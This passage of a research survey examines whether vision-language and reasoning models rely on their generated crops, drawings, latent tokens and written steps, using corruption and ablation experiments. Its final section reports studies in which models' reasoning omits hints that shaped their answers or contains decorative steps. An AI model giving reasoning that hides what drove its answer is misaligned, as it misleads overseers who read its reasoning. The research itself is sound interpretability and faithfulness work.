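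Telling a model in words where to look can help even without a crop. Mao and colleagues reproduce another experiment on TreeBench in which researchers added the written coordinates of the relevant objects to the question. Accuracy rose for all six models, by 2.5 to 6.9 points. However, the researchers supplied correct coordinates, and a model choosing its own crop may select the wrong area.

On MathVerse, by contrast, blanking the tool results lowered DeepEyesV2's score to about its level without tools. The model therefore did use the results, and they accounted for the whole gain, but Guo and colleagues don't separate the effect of returned pictures from that of returned numbers.

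On ChartQA and MathVerse, deleting the tool call but keeping its result did more damage than forbidding tools. Lost information can't explain this, because the model had neither the call nor the result when tools were forbidden. An unexplained result in the middle of a solution probably disrupted the model's reasoning. Any drop from blanking the results could also come partly from disruption, since the model doesn't normally receive empty placeholders.

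Thyme's chart answers give a rough idea of how much outcomes vary between runs. Thyme called a tool on only 16 chart questions, compared with 7,499 for DeepEyesV2, so blanking the tool results could have affected very few of Thyme's answers. The outcome still changed on about 4% of the chart questions, and nearly all of that change must come from running the model again. For DeepEyesV2 the figure was about 9%, a good part of which may also come from rerunning the model.

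### Corrupting marked-up images

Yan and colleagues ran the largest study of corrupted drawings. It uses 1,200 problems, 100 in each of 12 categories. Six categories use diagrams and puzzles, such as geometry and physics problems. Two ask about objects in computer-rendered 3D scenes, and four use real-world or realistic images, with tasks such as controlling a robot.

The model requests each edit by giving coordinates, for instance to highlight an object, draw a line or enlarge a region. The image editor that makes the edit doesn't receive the correct answer or an instruction to solve the problem, and the model isn't told when a returned picture is corrupted. The table shows overall accuracy.

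| Model | Text reasoning | Drawings planned, not carried out | Drawings returned | Corrupted drawings returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Only o3 did better with drawings than with text, by 0.3 points. Corruption lowered every model's score by 0.9 to 4.4 points.

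GPT-5.5 did worse on geometry problems when it used drawings. It solved 81% with text reasoning, 60% when it planned drawings that were never made, and 46% when the drawings were made and returned to it. So 21 points of the 35-point drop occurred even when the model saw no drawings. The instructions may explain part of the drop. The model was told to give a complete solution when reasoning in text, but to work one step at a time in the other two conditions. When drawings were returned, it was also told to draw in the first step, even if the problem didn't need a drawing.

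The geometry score was 55% with corrupted drawings, nine points higher than with the intended ones. With 100 problems per condition, that difference could easily be chance. Still, the result suggests that the intended drawings were of little use, since deliberately wrong ones did not lower the score. Many of the intended drawings were themselves flawed. Across all the diagram problems, GPT-5.5's drawings averaged 0.595 out of 1 for carrying out the requested edit correctly.

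Averaging the four models shows where the corruption mattered:

| Group | Text reasoning | Planned only | Returned | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagrams and puzzles | 47.5% | 44.5% | 43.0% | 42.9% |
| 3D scenes | 63.4% | 64.9% | 63.6% | 50.0% |
| Real-world images | 39.1% | 38.9% | 38.8% | 38.4% |

Almost all the loss was in the 3D scenes, where o3 fell from 67.5% to 48.0%, Qwen3-VL from 57.0% to 40.0%, Gemini from 77.5% to 64.5% and GPT-5.5 from 52.5% to 47.5%.

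Yan and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 score how much each model's later reasoning used the returned picture. In the 3D scenes, corrupting the picture lowered accuracy by 3.5 points on problems where the score was 0, 10.3 where it was 0.5 and 15.5 where it was 1. The drop did not grow steadily with the score on diagrams and real-world images. A trace that appears to use the picture is therefore a fair sign that the model relies on it in the 3D scenes, but a poor one on the other tasks. Qwen3-VL had the highest average score for using its pictures, 0.871, and the lowest accuracy of the four models.

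### How much of the change is ordinary variation?

Corrupting the drawings changed 52.0% of GPT-5.5's answers, 50.6% of o3's, 32.7% of Gemini's and 54.2% of Qwen3-VL's. Yan and colleagues don't report rerunning the models with the original drawings, so these percentages include any answers that would have changed without the corruption. Each condition also seems to have been run from the beginning, in which case the text before the first drawing could differ too.

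The variation appears to be large. Most of the problems require a free-form answer, and the models got more than half of them wrong on average. A model that can't solve a problem can easily give a different wrong answer each time. In the robot-control category, accuracy was between 0% and 4% in every condition, so nearly every change there would be from one wrong answer to another. Gemini, the most accurate model, changed the fewest answers, and Qwen3-VL, the least accurate, changed the most, as one would expect if many of the changes came from uncertainty about hard problems.

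Random variation is unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy on 3D scenes, because it changes answers in both directions and the net loss was 13.6 points over 800 pairs of answers. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the loss is more than five standard errors. This loss is the strongest evidence among these studies that models rely on pictures from a tool.

Disruption from the editing itself could still explain some of the loss, and Yan and colleagues didn't report how often the new answer matched what the corrupted picture showed. A check on the quality of the corruption suggests real reliance on the pictures, but it covers few cases. Among the 68 inspected cases where the corruption had no failures, right answers fell from 29 to 23. Among the 26 with exactly one failure, they rose from 10 to 13.

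### How a model can depend on a picture that doesn't help it

The models answered 63.6% of questions about the 3D scenes correctly with returned drawings and 63.4% with text reasoning. When the drawings were wrong, the models missed about a fifth of the questions they had answered correctly with returned drawings. Both results happen if a model reads information from the drawing that it could also have read from the original scene.

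In one published counting example, o3 counted two objects when the drawing marked the relevant ones correctly and five when the markings were corrupted. If o3 would also have counted two in the original scene, the correct drawing didn't improve its answer, but it miscounted with the corrupted one because it had stopped checking the scene. Similarly, copying a phone number onto a slip of paper and dialing from the slip doesn't make the call more likely to succeed, but a copying mistake will send it to the wrong number.

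Gains and losses can also cancel out. Between the runs with planned drawings and those with returned drawings, the outcome changed on about 20% of problems, while average accuracy fell by only one point. Some of those changes are again ordinary variation. But the balance depended on whether the editor had carried out the request, which random variation wouldn't explain. In the 3D scenes:

| Quality of the drawing | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
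|---|---|---|
| Request not carried out | 6.4% | 15.7% |
| Partly carried out | 12.8% | 12.2% |
| Fully carried out | 8.5% | 8.2% |

Bad drawings lowered accuracy. Even when the editor did exactly what the model had asked, the net gain over planning alone was 0.3 points. A better editor would therefore prevent some losses, but these results give little reason to expect it to raise accuracy much. However, the groups contain different problems, and an easy scene may be both easier to edit and easier to solve.

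Planning a drawing may provide much of the benefit, because a model has to identify and locate an object to request a mark on it. The four models' average accuracy on 3D scenes was highest when they planned drawings that were never made, although the lead over text reasoning was only 1.5 points. DeepEyesV2's results with blanked tool outputs on TreeBench and ChartQA also fit this explanation.

### Why the studies disagree

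The experiments changed the pictures in different ways and measured different effects.

| Study | Task | What replaced the picture | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Small objects in photographs (V\* Bench) | Another part of the photograph | −1.1 and −1.6 points |
| Yang, Zhu and Huang | Photographs, charts, logic and mathematics | Nothing | −1.5 to +0.6 points |
| Guo and colleagues, DeepEyesV2 | Mathematics (MathVerse) | An empty placeholder | −4.2 points |
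| Yan and colleagues | 3D scenes | A false version of the picture | −13.6 points |
| Yan and colleagues | Diagrams and puzzles | A false version of the picture | −0.1 points |

The type of replacement could explain why the effects are small on photographs and large on 3D scenes, even if the models treat their pictures in the same way. When a picture is missing or cropped from the wrong place, a model can still use the original photograph, whereas a false version of the scene supplies a wrong answer. If a model uses its drawing but can also manage without it, only the false version will hurt its performance much.

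Liu and colleagues report direct effects, while Yan and colleagues report something closer to total effects. If models describe a picture once and then work from the description, the total effect will be much larger than the direct one.

The type of task may explain why the same kind of corruption had almost no effect on diagrams, which these two differences can't explain. In a geometry problem, the lengths and angles are often in the question or the original figure, and the model can calculate with them. A question about a 3D scene depends more on what is visible, so a count or a color in the picture may be the answer itself. It may also be easier for an editor to corrupt a 3D scene convincingly. Changing an object's color is simple, while making a plausible diagram of a different geometry problem takes some understanding of geometry. The published quality check doesn't break down its failures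 by task, so it doesn't show whether the corrupted scenes were more convincing than the corrupted diagrams.

A cropping tool returns an exact copy of the region the model chose, while an image editor redraws part of the picture and often makes mistakes. Flawed edits help explain why drawing lowered some scores in the study by Yan and colleagues, but not why crops failed to help DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and Thyme. Those crops were accurate even when the models chose the wrong region.

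The models also differ. Those that search photographs have about 7 billion parameters and learned to crop through RL. Yan and colleagues tested larger, general-purpose models and gave them an editing procedure in the prompt, so the models are unlikely to be imitating a format they learned from training on that procedure. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the newest models in any of these tests, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

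The most direct way to distinguish between the explanations for crops would be to give DeepEyes a crop of a green handbag alongside a photograph of a red one, then let it rewrite everything after the crop. None of these studies tried this. If the answer became "green", the model would have been using its crops, and the small effects found so far would reflect the fixed text and the harmless replacements.

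## Do models use the images and visual tokens they generate themselves?

Some models depend heavily on the images and visual tokens they generate, but many models built to reason with latent visual tokens are just as accurate when researchers replace those tokens with irrelevant ones. One might expect generated pictures to matter more than crops, because a crop repeats part of a photograph the model already has, whereas a drawing of a puzzle after the next move may be the model's only record of a result it worked out.

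### A model that answers in pictures

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VBVR-Pro*, found that one model lost most of its score when they removed the pictures it had drawn. They wrote programs that generate 300 types of visual problem, such as mazes, sliding puzzles and rotating blocks, with their solutions. They fine-tuned SenseNova-U1, a unified model, on 1.25 million examples covering 250 of these types. When a problem takes several steps, the model writes what should happen next, draws the result and continues from there. Its answer is also a picture, which a program grades from 0 to 1 with partial credit.

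The test covers 100 problem types, and the model had trained on half of them. Xu and colleagues altered the model's intermediate steps and let it continue:

| What changed | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.638 |
| Intermediate text removed | 0.533 |
| Intermediate text contradicted | 0.530 |
| Intermediate pictures obscured with noise | 0.190 |
| Intermediate pictures removed | 0.099 |
| Picture supplied with the problem removed | 0.064 |

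Removing the pictures hurt performance far more than removing the text. Reversing the text's meaning, for example by changing "left" to "right", hurt no more than deleting the text, so the model probably relied mostly on the pictures for directions.

The model clearly relies on its pictures, but it may need them for drawing as much as for reasoning. Its answer has to be a picture of the whole scene with the pieces in their new places, and it has probably learned to make this by changing its latest picture. Without that picture, it could choose the right move and still draw the board badly. A model that draws a route but answers in words, as ThinkMorph does on mazes, wouldn't be marked wrong just for drawing badly.

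It is also hard to see how removing intermediate pictures could lower the score to 0.099. About 70% of the 300 problem types require only one picture, the answer itself, so there is no earlier picture to remove. If the test has a similar mix, and the model does about as well on those problems as on the rest, the score should have stayed above 0.44. The model may draw its answer twice. *Oddin* (Ko, Kim and Kang, 2026) tested the model's successor and scored the last picture from its reasoning, to exclude pictures it redrew in its final reply. If SenseNova-U1 also redraws its answer, removing the "intermediate" pictures would have removed a finished answer that the model was about to copy.

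Xu and colleagues write in their introduction that replacing an intermediate picture can redirect the final answer, but the interventions they report only removed pictures or added noise. A more informative test would swap in a picture of the board after a different legal move and check whether the model continues from that position.

### How training creates dependence

The same researchers also trained versions of the model without some of these steps. One learned from solutions with meaningless placeholder text, and another from solutions with a single picture. The full model scored 0.638.

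| Step | Removed from the trained model | Left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful text | 0.533 | 0.629 |
| Earlier pictures | 0.099 | 0.527 |

Taking the earlier pictures away from the trained model lowered its score by 0.539, to 0.099, but a model that had learned to work with one picture scored 0.527, only 0.111 less than the full model. A model can therefore depend heavily on steps that a differently trained model largely does without. The drop to 0.099 measures how much this model relies on its pictures, while the comparison with 0.527 is a better guide to how useful they are.

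Even the 0.111 may overstate how much pictures help reasoning, because on some problem types the scorer also judges the process, which one picture can't fully show. On familiar problem types, the score for transforming objects fell from 0.541 to 0.323, while the score for perception barely changed, from 0.621 to 0.608. The effect also depends on the model. ThinkMorph, trained on the same problems, scored 0.373 with several pictures and 0.349 with one.

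### A few tokens instead of a picture

*SenseNova-U1.5* (2026) introduces the successor model and reports a new best result on these problems. It concludes that generated images can serve as an intermediate representation for reasoning, but higher scores alone can't show this. Ko and colleagues tested whether the model needs full pictures by replacing each intermediate picture with a block of four latent tokens. Their version, Oddin, draws only the final answer.

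On 700 problems of seven types, Oddin averaged 0.65. The original model averaged 0.52 when it drew every step and 0.39 when it reasoned in text. But Oddin had also trained on 17,051 successful solutions to problems of these types and the original model had not, so the gain doesn't show that latent tokens are better than pictures.

When the researchers hid all the latent tokens from Oddin as it drew its answer, accuracy fell on most problem types, and to nearly zero on three. One of the three was a sliding puzzle, on which Oddin scored 0.43 with its tokens, while the original model had scored 0.56 using text alone. Oddin had therefore come to depend on tokens for a task that the original model did better without them.

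Oddin's design makes this dependence likely. Training changed only how the model processes the latent blocks and when it starts them or draws the answer, so nearly everything it learned was available only through the tokens.

Hiding only some of the blocks gave more specific evidence. In a task about spinning objects, hiding the last blocks did more harm than hiding the first ones, and in a join-the-dots task the reverse was true. If the damage came only from missing tokens, it shouldn't matter which ones the researchers hid. However, each test used only 30 problems.

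### Latent tokens that make no difference

Most systems with latent visual tokens answer in words. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four of them (ILVR, LVR, LanteRn and Monet), all with 3 or 7 billion parameters. While reasoning, each model produces a short block of latent tokens, often between 6 and 12, and then continues in words. Training made these tokens more like the encoding of a helpful picture, usually a crop of the original image.

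The researchers replaced the tokens with an encoding of part of an unrelated image, random noise or zeros. They also tried skipping the tokens and supplying correct ones made from the helpful picture. The table shows accuracy on VisCoT, a set of questions about details in images that was used to train three of the models. The LanteRn and Monet results are for the versions trained with RL.

| Tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
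|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62% | 73% | 83% | 83% |
| From an unrelated image | 64% | 73% | 82% | 81% |
| Noise | 61% | 74% | 82% | 82% |
| Zeros | 59% | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| None | 60% | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| Correct | 63% | 77% | 83% | 86% |

Viveiros and colleagues compared the accuracy of six model versions on three benchmarks when the models used their own tokens and when those tokens were replaced. No model was significantly more accurate with its own tokens than with every replacement on any benchmark. For every model, at least one uninformative replacement came within a point of the model's own tokens or did better. Correct tokens added at most 4 points, so the poor quality of the models' own tokens can't be the whole problem. The researchers call this latent bypass, meaning that the model reaches its answer without relying on the tokens.

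Here the models regenerated everything after the replacement, so fixed text can't explain these results, although it might explain those of the crop experiment by Liu and colleagues. Individual answers could still have changed even though accuracy stayed similar.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, reached a similar result. They replaced all of Monet's visual tokens with the same fixed vector for every question. Accuracy went from 82.7% to 83.3% on V\* Bench and from 71.1% to 70.1% on HR-Bench 4K. They also tested Mirage, the model from *Machine Mental Imagery*, on maps where it has to find a path around holes in ice. When they replaced its visual tokens with noise that had the same average and spread, accuracy went from 77.0% to 76.2%.

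### What the tokens contain, or that they are there

Latent tokens can affect a model's accuracy even if their content doesn't matter. Viveiros and colleagues also used GQA, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning about an image. Two of the models reacted in opposite ways:

| Tokens | LVR | Monet before RL |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| From an unrelated image | 76.7% | 69.8% |
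| Noise | 81.1% | 41.7% |
| Zeros | 80.5% | 33.8% |
| None | 83.7% | 33.1% |

Monet lost more than half its accuracy when its latent tokens were removed, but it did almost as well with tokens from an unrelated image as with its own. It seems to need something resembling an ordinary latent token at that point, regardless of which image the token came from. LVR did better with no tokens than with its own. There is little evidence that either model uses its tokens as a working state.

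Li and colleagues saw something similar in Mirage. Realistic noise barely reduced accuracy, but setting the model's visual tokens to nearly zero cut it from 77.0% to 35.5% because the model began to repeat itself. A large drop in accuracy after an unnatural replacement is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its visual states. The same doubt applies to Xu and colleagues' results with noisy and missing pictures.

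Counting correct answers can also miss a small effect. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) instead measures the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer. With the rest of the context fixed, replacing the eight latent tokens that the answer attended to most lowered this probability from 0.70 to 0.59 in the paper's own model, ReaLVR. The drop was smaller in Monet and LVR. These drops show that the models depend somewhat on the tokens, but even a 0.11 drop may change few answers.

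A model's answer can depend on the tokens it generates even if the reasoning didn't take place in them. *CALR* (2026) treats dependence on the tokens and reasoning in them as two separate requirements. For example, a model might work out its answer from the input image and store only the result in a latent token. Replacing that token would change the answer, but the token would contain none of the reasoning steps.

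### Why the tokens contain so little

The content of the tokens may make little difference because the tokens hardly vary between questions. Viveiros and colleagues found that a model's tokens for different questions had an average cosine similarity of between 0.82 and 0.98, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. For each of 300 questions, they then looked for the correct tokens that were most similar to the model's own. These belonged to that question in at most 3.3% of cases, compared with 0.3% by chance.

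Li and colleagues found that the tokens also grow more alike as a block continues. To see what Monet's tokens contained, they gave the model the tokens in place of the image and asked 30 new questions about the same objects. The model did worse than models that guessed from the question alone, although accuracy reached about 77% when the image was available. However, the tokens came from a different question about each object, so they might have encoded its color, for example, when the new question was about its material.

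Luo and colleagues explain why this collapse can be permanent. Once a model's later predictions stop depending on its latent tokens, changing a token no longer changes the training loss, so training provides almost no signal for improving the tokens.

The training pictures also do little to make a model use its tokens. Viveiros and colleagues trained one copy of LanteRn as usual and another with placeholder tokens that contained no picture information. They gave the first copy correct tokens during the test, but both copies scored 79%. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) identifies the general problem that a model with latent tokens can still use the original image when it answers.

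### Describing the picture in words

Li and colleagues responded by removing the latent tokens. They took Monet's training examples, replaced each intermediate picture with a written description of it, and kept the 17,000 best. The resulting model, CapImagine, scored 85.9% on V\* Bench, compared with 83.3% for Monet. When they trained Monet on the same 17,000 examples, it scored 79.6%.

They also had another model rewrite CapImagine's descriptions so that they led to a wrong answer, and accuracy on V\* Bench fell to 22.5%. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the text has much more causal influence than latent tokens. But the tests weren't equivalent, because the altered text supported a particular wrong answer, while Monet's replacement tokens carried no information about the question. A fairer test would have given CapImagine descriptions of unrelated images, or replaced Monet's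 tokens with ones made from a picture that implied a wrong answer.

The descriptions were also less useful than the 63-point fall suggests. When the researchers trained the model on the same examples with one placeholder token in place of each description, it scored 82.7% on V\* Bench. On HR-Bench 4K, it scored 74.1% whether it was trained with the descriptions or the placeholders.

### Tokens that add information

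If models bypass their tokens because the input image already has the same information, hiding that information should make them use the tokens. Viveiros and colleagues retrained LanteRn on images with the part needed to answer the question covered. They still made the correct tokens from the hidden content, so the model could find the evidence only in those tokens.

| Tokens supplied during the test | Ordinary images | Relevant part covered |
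|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 75% |
| From an unrelated image | 78% | 61% |
| Noise | 79% | 59% |
| Zeros | 80% | 59% |

When the evidence in the image was covered, accuracy depended on the tokens. The most convincing result is that tokens from unrelated images lowered accuracy by 14 points, even though they resemble normal ones. LanteRn can therefore learn to use the content of its tokens. But the researchers supplied the correct tokens, which a model could not have generated itself from an image that lacked the evidence.

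They also built a more realistic task, the rotation puzzles that Zha and colleagues later adapted. The helpful picture shows the turned shape, which the model could in principle work out from the question. After training on 4,000 of these puzzles, LanteRn solved 86% with correct tokens and 33% with tokens it generated itself. It solved 30% with tokens from another puzzle and 25% with zeros, the same as guessing. A version trained with placeholders solved 34%.

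When LanteRn is given correct tokens, it only has to match the rotated shape to one of four options, so the 86% shows that it can read a picture of the solution, not that it can rotate a shape. The tokens it generated itself were no better than placeholders and, as in the other tests, were nearly identical from one puzzle to the next.

### The same puzzles with better drawings

WM-VLM, which solved 87.5% of the flat rotation puzzles, generates more detailed visual states. Zha and colleagues added a small four-layer branch to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The branch draws the turned shape by refining random noise into 361 vectors, arranged in a 19 × 19 grid. These vectors imitate what the model's visual encoder would produce from a real picture of the shape, and they stay in the context while the model continues in words.

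Training has two stages. In the first, only the new branch learns, by predicting the encoding of the next correct picture. In the second, the language model learns to reason from the states that the branch generates, including flawed ones, and the training loss covers only the text. When the researchers tried to teach both skills from the start, accuracy stayed near chance.

They also built a version that turns its states into pixels, and trained it for the same number of steps. Altering the states had opposite results in the two versions:

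| What the model received | Vectors | Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Its own states | 87.50% | 47.25% |
| Its own states, with the parts shuffled | 81.50% | 48.25% |
| Random vectors | 23.50% | – |
| Zeros or an all-white picture | 14.00% | 49.25% |

The pixel version did no better with its own drawings than with blank images. Its accuracy was close to the 48.25% that text-only fine-tuning reached on these puzzles. It had apparently learned to solve the puzzles it could without using its drawings.

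The version with vectors fell to about the level of guessing when given random ones. With zeros it did even worse, getting 56 of 400 answers correct, where guessing would get about 100. Losing information can reduce a model to guessing but shouldn't make it do much worse than that. The zeros must also have disrupted the model in some other way, perhaps by preventing it from giving a valid answer. Random vectors could have caused some disruption too, since Monet did much worse with noise even though it didn't use what its tokens contained.

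Other results make it likely that WM-VLM does use its states. Its accuracy on these puzzles was 39 points higher than the text-only model's, while the pixel version, which also generated intermediate states, showed no such gain. Accuracy also rose as the states improved. Zha and colleagues stopped the first stage of training at different points and ran the second stage from each. With fewer than about 25,000 first-stage steps, WM-VLM did about as well as text-only fine-tuning. With more, its states resembled the correct ones much more closely and its accuracy rose sharply.

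Swapping in a different state would give more direct evidence of whether the model uses the states it generates. The wrong options in a rotation puzzle show the shape after other rotations, so a researcher could give the model the state for one of those rotations and see whether it picks the matching option. The tests on WM-VLM didn't include this swap.

### How good does a drawing have to be?

A drawing can be useful without being exact. Zha and colleagues tested WM-VLM on three-dimensional puzzles with unfamiliar shapes and compared each state it generated with the correct states from the whole test set. The closest match was the right one in 13.4% of cases, yet the model solved 71.8% of the puzzles. It solved 86.6% when the closest match was right and 69.5% when it was wrong.

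These figures are compatible because the model only has to choose among four options, not pick out one state from hundreds, and a rough drawing may be enough to rule out three of them. Some of these puzzles may not need a drawing, since a model with text-only fine-tuning solved 55.5% of them. But WM-VLM's accuracy fell to 20.4% when it received random vectors instead, so it either relied on its rough states or could not work normally without them.

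Generating states closer to the correct ones didn't always improve accuracy. Using fewer vectors for each drawing made the generated states match the correct ones more closely, but accuracy on familiar flat puzzles fell. A coarse picture is easier to reproduce but contains less detail to reason from. Giving more weight to the quality of the states during the second stage also improved them without reliably raising accuracy.

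### What separates used states from ignored ones?

**Redundancy with the input** explains the clearest contrast. LanteRn did not use its visual tokens when the image already showed what they encoded, but it did use them when the researchers covered that part of the image. Redundancy can't explain the difference between WM-VLM's two versions, because both drew the same rotated shapes for the same puzzles.

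The poor quality of the states is a more likely explanation there. A model is unlikely to learn to use states that are usually uninformative, and WM-VLM gained nothing from its states until they were good enough. LanteRn's rotation results show that the abilities to use and produce states can develop separately.

**Training on the model's own outputs** may help because it exposes the model to the kind of flawed states it will produce at test time. LanteRn learned to read correct tokens on the rotation puzzles but then had to answer from its own collapsed ones, whereas WM-VLM trained on states it had generated. Such training doesn't ensure that a model relies on its outputs, since Monet also trains on tokens it has generated and still did almost as well with tokens from an unrelated image. It isn't required either, because the model that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned learned from correct pictures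 and still depended heavily on its own.

These experiments don't show how much each factor contributes, because WM-VLM and LanteRn differ in size, in the number of vectors in each drawing, in how they generate those vectors and in whether they train on their own states. To isolate the effect of training on its own states, researchers could run WM-VLM's second stage on correct states instead and then test the model with the states it generates.

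## Are written reasoning steps used any more reliably?

Models seem to rely on written steps more than on drawings, especially when a problem is too hard to solve without writing anything down. On easier problems, a model often settles on an answer early and then writes steps that don't change it. A separate problem is that models don't write down everything that influenced their answers.

### The first tests of written reasoning

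Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model usually wrote three to six sentences before answering. In one test, the researchers cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model rewrite everything after it, which gives something close to a total effect. The last two columns show the share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers intervened.

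| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed when cut short | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic exam | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Text completion | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
| Harder school science | 88% | 90% | 5% | 11% |
| Easier school science | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the logic exam, written reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, but cutting it short changed about a quarter of the answers. As with some of the drawings, how much the reasoning helped didn't match how much the answers depended on it.

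Lanham and colleagues also tested two other ways reasoning might help. When they replaced the reasoning with a string of dots, accuracy did not rise above the level without reasoning, so the extra tokens alone did not help this model. When another model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question, accuracy stayed almost the same, so the benefit did not come from information hidden in the exact wording.

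Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion did. The larger model may have already known more of the answers. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a follow-up on other model families, is named for this problem with the measure. Results on addition problems support the explanation, since models of every size relied on their written steps more when there were more numbers to add.

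### Leaving out a cause and ignoring a step

Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's explanation mentions what influenced its answer. As Lanham and colleagues describe the experiment, the prompt contained worked examples that favored a particular answer. The model gave that answer and justified it without mentioning the examples.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the reasoning revealed that the model had used the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the reasoning in that test revealed this 1% to 20% of the time. It also cites rates of 39.7% to 89.9% for the 12 open-weight models tested in *Lie to Me* (2026), where the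 training method predicted the rate better than model size did.

These rates measure how often a model leaves out a cause, which is different from ignoring its own steps. Suppose a hint points to option C, and the model writes an argument for C and answers C. If we replace the argument with one for B and the model answers B, it was using its written argument, even though it left out the hint. Another model might mention the hint and then add sentences that have no effect on its answer. Jia and colleagues found something similar in two models. When they blocked each model's access to its reasoning, the answers changed less for the model that acknowledged hints more often.

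An omission may also depend on which solution a researcher samples. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes an experiment that sampled many solutions to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that a small model, gemma-3-4b, acknowledged it at least once rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts. More attempts made little difference when the hint was a pattern of black squares or metadata. A model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its solutions has about an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but a person who reads a single solution will usually see no mention of it.

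### Which sentences change the answer?

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for the sentences that matter most in 20 long solutions to hard mathematics problems, written by a 14-billion-parameter model and averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote it again. They then compared the final answers, using only the rewrites that differed in meaning from the original.

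Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations mattered less, although they had seemed most important in a simpler test that made the model answer immediately after each sentence. For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. A decision to check the leading digit would change the answer, and once the model has made it, the subtraction is more or less inevitable.

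In many solutions, the model settles on its answer long before the reasoning ends. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made three models answer after every sentence. They kept only solutions in which reasoning had clearly changed the outcome, which excluded questions the models could answer at once. Confidence usually jumped in a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump often came within the first 13% to 23% of the reasoning in gemma-4-26B, and within the first 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

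They then changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems:

| Numbers changed | Same answer after changes before the jump | Same answer after changes after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The experiment's design exaggerates the difference. When the researchers changed the early numbers, they also removed the later text, so the model had no unaltered copy of the calculation. When they changed the later numbers, the model still had the correct early calculation.

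In much of the later text, the model checks its work. Scalena and colleagues describe this text as having little or no causal influence, but a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged even if the model would have changed its answer had it found one. To test whether the checking is real, one could insert an error before the check and see whether the model catches it. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues found that moments of apparent doubt occurred almost only in solutions where the model's internal state also showed a large change of belief. On easy factual questions, however, they could read the final answer from the internal state of two large models long before the text revealed it. This happened much less on hard, multi-step science questions.

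Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored individual steps by making small changes to the numbers in them. They did this once with the preceding text intact, to see whether the step was needed, and once with the preceding numbers also altered, to see whether the step could lead the model to the answer without that support. The score is half the sum of the two effects on the model's confidence in its original answer:

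score = ½ (|effect with intact context| + |effect with altered context|).

They call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. A May 2026 update reports results for newer models on a set of competition-style mathematics problems. About 35% of the steps from Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters, were decorative, as were nearly 60% of those from Qwen3.6-35B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps did not reduce accuracy much, but deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

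They also trained a smaller model on solutions with the low-scoring steps removed. Its accuracy stayed at 88%, and its average solution fell from 732 tokens to 488. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but the new solutions are 66% as long as the old ones, so the reduction is one third. Still, because accuracy did not fall, the model must not have needed every step it had been writing.

Zhao and colleagues found that later steps tended to score higher, which seems to contradict the early commitment that Scalena and colleagues observed. Much of the difference comes from the methods. Zhao and colleagues score a step by asking the model for the answer immediately after it, and a late step often states the result. When the earlier numbers are altered, that step may be the only place where the right result still appears.

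### Necessary together, dispensable one at a time

Basu and Chakraborty removed one sentence at a time from the solutions of 16 models. This changed 0.1% of GPT-5.4's answers when it classified reviews as positive or negative, and 8.8% of its answers on school mathematics. It changed 4.8% of Claude Opus 4.6's mathematics answers.

Removing a sentence from a model's written reasoning reveals little about whether the model uses the reasoning as a whole. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the mathematics problems with written steps and 2% without them, yet removing a sentence changed only 1.4% of its answers. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that this model benefits from having steps but not from their content. A simpler explanation is that the steps repeat information. If someone deletes "30 × 4 = 120" from a solution and the next line is "120 + 15 = 135", the model still has the 120.

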